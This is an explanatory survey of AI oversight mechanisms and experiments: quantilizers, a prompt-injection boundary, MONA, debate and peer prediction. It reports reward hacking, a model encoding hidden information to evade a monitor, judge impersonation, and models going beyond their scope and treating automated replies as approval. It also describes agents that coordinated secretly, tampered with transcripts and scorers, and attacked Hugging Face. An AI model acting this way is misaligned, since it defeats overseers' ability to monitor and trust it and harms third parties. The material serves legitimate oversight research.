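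A bonus equal to the value that a participant's disclosure adds to the outcome isn't always enough to make it disclose. Suppose the first bidder in an auction knows about a feature of the item and values the item at 3, while the second bidder values it at 0 before learning about the feature and at 2 afterwards. The first bidder wins either way, so disclosing the feature adds no value and earns no bonus, but it raises the price the first bidder pays from 0 to 2. Pram and Schipper instead set the bonus high enough to cover the most that a participant could lose in the auction by disclosing.

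With this bonus, reporting fully and honestly is a participant's best choice at every stage, whatever the others do, as far as the participant can foresee. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what anyone might reveal. It only has to commit to the payment rules and to choosing the most valuable outcome given everything reported. The proof relies on participants being able to hide awareness but not to claim awareness they don't have, much as a model in Bergemann and colleagues' framework can hide a skill but can't fake one.

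The other participants share the cost of the bonus equally, so the bonus doesn't create a deficit. But they may regret taking part. In the example with values of 2 and 3, the second bidder wins at a price of 2 and gains 1. If it then has to pay for a bonus of 1.5, it ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had stayed away. A participant that suspects others know something it doesn't may therefore refuse to join.

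Pram and Schipper note in *Supplementary Appendix to “Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness”* (2025) that participants might also raise irrelevant possibilities to collect the bonus. A harm that no participant has thought of stays off the combined list. The bonus also covers only what a participant would lose within the auction. An AI system that could exploit an undisclosed weakness later would lose more by revealing it, so the bonus might not be enough to get it to disclose the weakness.

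### Choosing at random from a trusted source

An overseer can also limit harms that nobody has thought of by restricting how strongly a system optimises the overseer's measure. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

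Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that the overseer trusts, such as the changes that careful programmers would make to a program. It ranks these actions by their measured score, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses one at random in proportion to its original probability. If the trusted source takes an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a), which is at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

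Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million changes by careful programmers sabotages the tests. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses such a change at most once in 10,000 times, even if sabotage gets the highest score, while a system that always took the highest-scoring change would choose sabotage every time. The overseer doesn't need to list the harms, because the same limit applies to all of them.

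The limit also applies to rare successes, so it restricts performance. If only one in a million trusted attempts solves a difficult problem, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

| Fraction kept, q | Average percentile of the chosen action's score | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 95th | 1 in 100,000 |
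| 0.01 | 99.5th | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995th | 1 in 100 |

The limit weakens when the system makes many choices. If each choice carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, 10,000 independent choices have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action. The risk can grow faster if the harm requires a sequence of actions. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each of two steps separately, the probability of a harmful pair of steps can rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. Choosing the whole plan at once keeps the original limit, but the overseer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

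A quantilizer's safety depends on how safe that distribution is. If careful programmers introduce a serious flaw once in 1,000 changes, the quantilizer may do so once in 10. A model trained to imitate them may add mistakes of its own, and the quantilizer can make those more likely too. An action must also do the same harm whether a person or the system takes it. Selling some shares may be harmless when one trader does it, but not when thousands of copies of an AI system do it at once.

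A larger action set doesn't weaken the limit if the trusted distribution stays the same. The quantilizer gives zero probability to any new action that the trusted source would never take, however capable the system becomes. But the procedure itself gives an agent with other goals no reason to follow it, so the overseer has to enforce it.

One way to do so is to draw 100 actions from the trusted source and let the AI system pick one. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being an action that causes a given harm, the chance that any of the 100 would cause it is at most 1 in 10,000. That limit also applies to the action the system picks, even if it always picks the most harmful one. The system must only be able to pick, without influencing the draws or adding an action of its own.

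## Experiments: what happens when the model is stronger or the attacker adapts

The quantilizer's limit on harm doesn't weaken as a system becomes more capable, but it assumes that the system can't influence the random draws. An experiment can test whether an assumption like this holds for a particular model, but only against what the participants try. Its results are therefore better evidence about future models if some participants tried things the designers had not foreseen.

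### A proven boundary beside a measured defence

A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence on a web page as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) presents a system with two protections against it, one proven and one only measured.

A small program outside the model, called the monitor, provides the proven protection. It ranks each input by where it came from. The operator's instruction ranks highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Text that draws on several inputs takes the lowest rank among them, so mixing a web page with the operator's instruction can't give the page more authority. The model works on the task set by the highest-ranking input. An outside action, such as sending an email, goes ahead only if the inputs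 that control it rank high enough.

Because there are only a few ranks, Shkolnikov could check every combination of inputs up to a certain size. In the 8,729 configurations checked, no untrusted input could change the task or authorise an action. Combining inputs never raises their rank, so the result holds for chains of any length. The proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, because the monitor checks only where a text came from, not its wording.

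The experiments measured protection of the answer's text. The model first rewrites untrusted inputs as plain facts, leaving out any commands, and then answers using passages labelled by source. Both steps depend on a model following instructions, so both can fail. With an unmodified 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the two steps raised the share of injected instructions that the system resisted from 27 to 94 per cent. The system still used web pages when answering. When a relevant fact appeared only on the web, it reported the fact and credited the source in 23 of 25 cases. Its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 77 to 73 per cent.

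Shkolnikov then had a different, larger model design attacks against the finished system.

| | Proven boundary | Measured defence |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The choice of task and any outside action | The text of the answer |
| Fixed attacks | 0 of 8 caused an action | 94% resisted (95% interval: 88 to 97) |
| Adaptive attacks | 0 of 12 caused an action | 87% resisted (95% interval: 70 to 95) |

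The measured defence seems to have weakened, but the intervals overlap, and the 87 per cent figure is based on 30 attacks, four of which succeeded. The result was the same for an attacker that knew how the defence worked and for one that saw only the system's answers. A third attacker, which coordinated instructions across several sources, failed in all 30 scenarios.

The 12 failed attempts to cause an action would be weak evidence without the proof. If attackers succeeded 22 per cent of the time, all 12 attempts would still fail in about one in 20 such experiments. The proof rules out success as long as the operator, the ranking of inputs, the monitor and the program that carries out actions work as intended. The attackers could only write text, so the experiment didn't test whether a capable agent could tamper with those components.

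The boundary also doesn't limit the content of the answer. In one case, the operator asked for a summary of two characters' relationship, but the system followed an injected instruction and wrote a haiku instead. The haiku was harmless, but an injected instruction could also produce a misleading summary that a person might act on.

The tests of the defence also covered less than the proof does, because they left out instructions disguised by encoding, which Shkolnikov assigns to a separate filter. Shkolnikov also ran the attacks on the defence, and invites other researchers to try to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) report that defences which do well against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers adapted.

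### Stronger agents under an unchanged reward

A rule can also fail because the agent it governs becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with small neural networks that controlled simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin doses and a plane in an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that expressed what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and, in the main experiments, varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

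Five of the nine flawed rewards led to behaviour that scored badly on the true reward. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. For example, one traffic reward measured average speed, although the designer wanted short journeys. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped those cars on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left some passengers stuck.

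Pan and colleagues also varied the action set directly. They rounded the network's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. Reducing the step from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, keeps all the old actions and adds new ones between them. With smaller steps, the flawed reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. An overseer who saw only the flawed reward would have had no warning that the extra actions were doing harm.

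Greater ability didn't always do harm. In the Atari game, one reward was for surviving a long time while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points, the true reward. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they survived without flying. The researchers had chosen the flawed reward but had not planned for this exploit.

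These agents each learned a single task, and the researchers could change one ability at a time. Comparisons of language models are harder to interpret because a rise in cheating may reflect greater ability as well as a stronger response to reward. This problem affects both the results from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues and comparisons of a commercial model with its successor.

### Out-of-scope attacks by successive models

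The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three OpenAI models a security test in a simulated environment where only some targets were in scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

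Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking could not restrain Astra because there was no chance of a refusal. The other two models never asked.

The percentages count completed attacks, so a model willing to attack but not skilled enough to succeed would count the same as an unwilling one. The increase from Sol to Astra could reflect greater skill, greater willingness or both. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. The models may also have behaved differently if they noticed signs of a simulation.

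Other tests found the opposite trend. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. So the newer model doesn't misbehave more in general, but one kind of misbehaviour can increase even when the total falls.

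Such totals also depend on what an evaluator can detect. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in these results. OpenAI measures how often Astra reasons about how it is being graded or monitored, but counts only reasoning that the model writes down. A model that cheated in a way reviewers didn't recognise, without writing about it, would appear well behaved on both measures.

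AISI's test looked for a known kind of failure. The institute found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but says a full assessment also requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed. It describes how to do this as an urgent and open technical question.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI's earlier simulated networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI later tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route, and published the results in December 2026. The test was whether a model could find its own route to administrative control of the company's research systems.

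AISI spent five months building a test network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

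The result has important limits. No person or AI system responded to the attacks, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. So the designers had misjudged the network as well as what the models could do in it.

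AISI had asked the models to break in, so the result shows whether they could, not whether they would have done so against instructions. Their ability still matters because Shkolnikov's proof assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor, and an overseer usually relies on ordinary computer security to make that true. In Zero Energy, the protections stopped one model in every run but did not stop its successor in any completed run. An overseer would therefore need to check the assumption again for each new model, even though the proof stays the same.

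### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Some training methods try to remove the incentive to cheat, so that the overseer doesn't have to detect each trick. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes one for tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in the next. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later.

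Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then a program that must pass them. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The agent's program would earn 0.6 on average with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Average reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
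|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests by 0.4. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either kind, so even a small bonus for thorough tests would make the agent prefer them. If trivial tests were easier to get right and therefore earned 0.95, MONA would favour them too.

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not any later situation or reward. The agent may still gain by misleading the person who gives the approval, but the result covers every trick that depends on a later reward, whether or not the overseer knows about the trick.

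The researchers tested MONA in three environments, each built around a trick they expected ordinary training to discover. The first was the coding task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and ten training runs for each method. Ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA produced lower measured scores but better programs. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it tried and learned.

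In the second environment, the same type of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example, by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

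The researchers expected the model to hide nationality somehow, but the model developed the code during training. It isn't clear that the monitor caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was inclined not to mention nationality before this training.

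The third environment was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw the first box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that considered more future steps learned to block the camera, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. The method also worked despite errors in the overseer's estimates. When the estimates were very inaccurate, the agent needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still choose a horizon short enough to keep it from learning to block the camera.

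MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the quality of that decision as the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to it. For the method to work, the overseer has to base approval on whether an action looks sensible in advance.

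The method also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that their coding agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer, like the look-up table in the earlier coding example. This gap may widen as models become more capable. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a model that can do more between responses can fit more of a plan into one step. The overseer can make the steps shorter, but must then judge more of them.

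Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare weaker and stronger language models, so their experiments don't show how MONA scales. Another drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't recognise. They give the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

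### Training against a critic

MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, but debate might. The theorems about debate mostly assume a judge that makes no mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judge is a weaker AI model with flaws that training can exploit. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model provides the reward.

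A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems. In the baseline, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge did not change during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the solver soon surpassed it.

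The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't train on them in either version, so they could see when rewards and accuracy diverged. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 per cent of the way, nearly all did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

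With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept most of its gains.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because an overseer without correct answers couldn't tell when the baseline's accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

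Slower training may explain part of the delay. The debate version used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. A longer baseline run with the same settings as the debate version would show how much of the delay came from the critic.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which kept training stable but could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with this limit, the critic began using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated.

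The experiment therefore included tricks its designers had not written into it, although all of them were messages to the judge. The researchers set the word limit in response to a trick they had already seen, much as an inspection rule is calculated for a known attack. Kenton and colleagues also mention parallel work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made solvers more accurate but critics increasingly won with false criticisms. They suggest that the problems in that study were too easy for the model, which led its researchers to weaken the model artificially.

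The critic in this study received no extra reward for conceding that a solution was correct, so by late in training it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The auditor trained by Agarwal and colleagues had the opposite problem and stopped challenging answers as errors became rare.

To test a larger gap in ability, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The models then learned to exploit the judge earlier in training, with or without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy close to the level debate reached with the normal judge. But the arguments became worse. Critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and solvers answered with capital letters and accusations.

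Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak because correct answers earned more reward. This supports the assumption that training rewards can override a model's instructions. They call the test relatively mild, because a model that had learned misaligned behaviour in earlier training might be harder to change.

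Mathematics problems have definite answers, and the judge and solver came from the same family of models. In tasks without definite answers, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Even in mathematics, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

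### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction avoids asking a weak judge whether an answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead ask a model, called the expert, to predict one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer),

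where P is the probability that the expert assigns. Suppose the expert gives the first answer a probability of 0.2. If the second answer raises this to 0.5, its author scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, its author scores about −0.69.

Participants take each role in turn and don't know whose answer the expert is predicting. An answer that tells the expert nothing new scores zero, which protects against one form of collusion. The two reviewers in the earlier example could gain by always reporting a good sign, but here that report scores zero if the expert already expects it.

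Under the main theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Honesty is best only if the others are honest too, so it is not a dominant strategy. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem allows different initial beliefs if the overseer uses enough participants and experts from the same population. In that case, no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by lying.

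The theorem's condition can require many participants and experts. The number depends on how much one answer can reveal about another and how much beliefs differ. Suppose each of those quantities is at most 1 on the paper's logarithmic scale, there are four possible answers, and the overseer wants ε to be 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. The condition then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Fewer might be enough in practice. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert.

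For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained the model to prefer it. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

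The evaluation experiments compared copies of the same model, some instructed to be honest and others to be deceptive. When these participants were 5 to 20 times larger than an ordinary AI judge, the judge was worse than random guessing at identifying the honest ones. Peer prediction improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and worked well when they were more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on the answer it sees, so an honest answer improves its prediction more and a deceptive one harms it more.

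However, results for individual pairs of models don't follow this pattern consistently.

| Expert | Participants | How often the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.5% |
| SmolLM, 360 million | SmolLM, 360 million | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.6% |

The first two pairs fit the explanation, but the last two don't. In the third, the deceptive copy scored higher more often than the honest one, even though the participants were larger than the expert. In the fourth, the method worked well even though the expert was larger than the participants. An overseer would therefore need to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. Strong performance on those questions might not carry over to harder ones.

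The results also varied by subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. Peer prediction may therefore be least useful for some of the questions on which an overseer has no other check.

The researchers designed the instructions or training that produced most of the deception in these experiments. They also tested a model from earlier work that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings, without being instructed to. Smaller experts again did better at detecting its deceptive answers. This was the study's closest test of deception that nobody had designed, although the researchers already knew the model was deceptive.

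The training experiment was also a limited test of the scoring rule. The researchers generated and scored the answers before the final round of training, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. In the baseline from Kenton and colleagues, the solver had that opportunity and learned to impersonate the judge. Peer prediction would need a similar test, in which a strong model trains continuously against a much weaker expert.

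The method also depends on how many participants are deceptive. In one experiment with four copies of a Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. If all the participants are copies of one misaligned model, they may all give the same false answer, and the expert would have no honest answer to compare it with.

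## Observation: agents and bidders that acted outside the designers' model

The experiments in the previous section tested whether a form of oversight would hold. In July 2026, AI agents broke the assumptions of a test that OpenAI was running to measure skill rather than oversight. Such a test is also a mechanism, because its rules turn an agent's actions into a score. Its designers usually assume a closed environment, in which the agent can affect only its own task.

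### A test for agents working alone

The test was ExploitGym, a published benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95 per cent of those that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

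Two reports describe what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

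| What the test relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board |
| Agents cannot reach outside systems | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| The specified weakness can lead to the flag | The benchmark's developers estimate that it cannot in 30 to 40 per cent of tasks |
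| The transcript shows what the agent did | In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had secretly replaced a command with a different one |

The agents found that they could leave text for one another in a shared service for installing software. OpenAI traces the first such message to 12 May, during training. By early July the agents' traffic had crashed the service. OpenAI's security team fixed a weakness it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know about the messages. Agents were leaving messages again less than a day after the tests restarted.

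The repair removed one known route but left agents free to look for others. Many of the routes they found were actions on the mechanism, in the sense used in the first section. About 1,200 agents shared results, so tests that should have been separate became a joint project. They also tried to alter the transcripts, replace the programs they had to attack, and interfere with the scoring.

### Tasks with no honest solution

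A guarantee that honesty is the best choice requires the honest action to be available, and an agent can't honestly pass an impossible task. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them.

Suppose a pass is worth 10 to an agent, and looking for a trick costs 1. If stopping earns nothing, looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the agent could instead earn 5 by correctly reporting that the task is impossible, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

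This remedy requires the overseer to know which tasks are impossible. Otherwise an agent could collect the reward by giving up on a task that is merely difficult. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness in a program can be exploited, so the benchmark's developers included impossible tasks by accident.

### Why the agents attacked another company

Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the benchmark's published paper, which also requires an agent to obtain the flag through the specified weakness. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had first seen the flag some other way.

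Much of the agents' later work aimed to make a false solution look genuine. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Some gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
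| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Direct assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, made these classifications, and METR did not check them in detail. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. The two motives are hard to separate, since a past solution could also show what the scorer accepts.

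OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack could not improve any agent's score. An overseer who had thought of the attack and entered its true reward into the inequalities would have concluded that it would bring no gain. But the agents chose based on the reward they expected. A mechanism must therefore make honesty the best choice under the rules agents believe are in force, which may differ from the rules the overseer wrote.

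### Agents that gave up their own chances

Most of the theory in earlier sections also assumes that each agent pursues its own reward. Some agents on the message board ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, to learn something useful to the others. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers for this, preferring those with little of their computing budget left. METR saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others while pursuing only their own tasks.

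This is a warning for debate and peer scoring, which rely on agents wanting to beat one another or to raise their own scores. But many of the volunteers thought they had already seen the flag improperly and would fail anyway, so they may have believed they were giving up little. OpenAI also trains models to work together in some settings, and thinks the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that training.

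Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". GPT-6 Astra similarly treated automated replies as approval in AISI's simulated attacks. A few agents on the board refused, and some objected to particular tactics.

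### When attacking seems worthwhile

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the decision to join the attack. A mean field game describes many similar participants, each responding to the group's overall behaviour rather than to particular individuals.

Let a pass be worth 1, and let π be the probability an agent assigns to the scorer checking how it obtained the flag. An agent that has already seen the flag improperly will pass only if there is no check, so its expected payoff is 1 − π. If it successfully alters the evidence, it is certain to pass, which is a gain of π. If someone catches it trying to do so, it loses the 1 − π it could have expected.

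Suppose an attacker expects to succeed in altering the evidence at a rate ψ, and expects to be caught at a rate η. Attacking is worthwhile if πψ is greater than (1 − π)η, or equivalently if

π > η/(η + ψ).

The full model adds a benefit to the group. Each attacker may find a method that works for everyone, at a rate a, and gives a weight ε to what others would gain from it. If M is the largest number of agents on the board at any time, as a share of all who ever join it, no agent attacks unless

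π > η/(η + ψ + εaM).

The extra term lowers the belief needed to start an attack, so an agent that cares about the others may attack when an agent that cares only about itself would not.

Leaving out the benefit to the group, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Expected rate of being caught, η | Expected rate of altering the evidence, ψ | An agent attacks if its belief in a check is above |
|---|---|---|
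| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | No belief below 100% is enough |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |

### Removing the reason to attack

The model suggests three ways to prevent an attack. One is to convince the agents that nobody will check how they obtained the flag. With π at zero, tampering has no benefit, so no agent attacks, whatever the other parameters are. But the test is then useless for detecting cheating. In Graber's simulations, more agents attack as they become more confident that there is a check, so a credible audit also gives them a stronger reason to tamper with it.

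Making OpenAI's scorer match the published one would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents already expected the stricter rule and the model depends only on what they expect. If the scorer had actually made the check, tampering could also have improved their scores.

Graber prefers to protect the record from tampering, for example by storing logs where agents can't change them. If agents can't alter the evidence, alone or as a group, and attacking carries some risk, no agent attacks unless it is certain it will be checked. The test can then keep its audit. Graber acknowledges that this result is close to true by definition, because the only benefit of attacking in the model is altering the evidence.

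The agents in the model have many different beliefs and abilities but only one reason to attack. In the real incident, attacks could have other benefits. About 30 of the 100 agents that METR classified seemed mainly to want solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent looking for a solution could have a reason to break into Hugging Face even if nobody could edit its transcript.

The remaining option is to increase the expected risk of being caught. A defender could plant false passwords that trigger an alert when used. The required risk, η, grows quickly with π, the agents' belief in a check. With ψ at 1 and no benefit to the group, η must be at least 1 if π is 50 per cent, and at least 9 if π is 90 per cent. Agents that watch others attack for days without consequences may also come to expect less risk, which the model doesn't represent.

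### How well the model fits

METR published data on when each agent found the board and began attacking. Of the 1,206 agents in the data, 684 attacked. For 32 hours, about 22 per cent of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to 92 per cent over about 13 hours. Graber tested the model on six features of the data, including the total number of attackers, the steady period before the rise, and the busiest hour.

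The original version reproduced the total and the time of the rise, but little else. Its overall fit was worse than that of an S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers and no theory of behaviour. Graber revised it in several stages, and the best versions match five of the six features, but they use the times of six discoveries that helped the attackers as inputs.

The thresholds in one of these versions could explain the two periods. Each discovery doubles ψ, the rate at which an attacker expects to be able to alter the evidence. Before the discoveries, only an agent more than 91 per cent sure of a check has a reason to attack. After all six, the threshold is 13.5 per cent. The few agents above the first threshold therefore attack from the beginning, others join in groups as discoveries lower the threshold, and those below 13.5 per cent never join. In this version, the final share of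 attackers is about 83 per cent instead of 92.

The agents in this version don't affect one another. Its success is therefore better evidence that agents with different beliefs responded to public discoveries than that they interacted in the ways a mean field game is designed to study. When Graber tried to have the attackers make the discoveries within the model, agents did better by waiting for others to make them, and the timing came out wrong. According to METR's records, a small number of coordinating agents and those they directed made the real discoveries.

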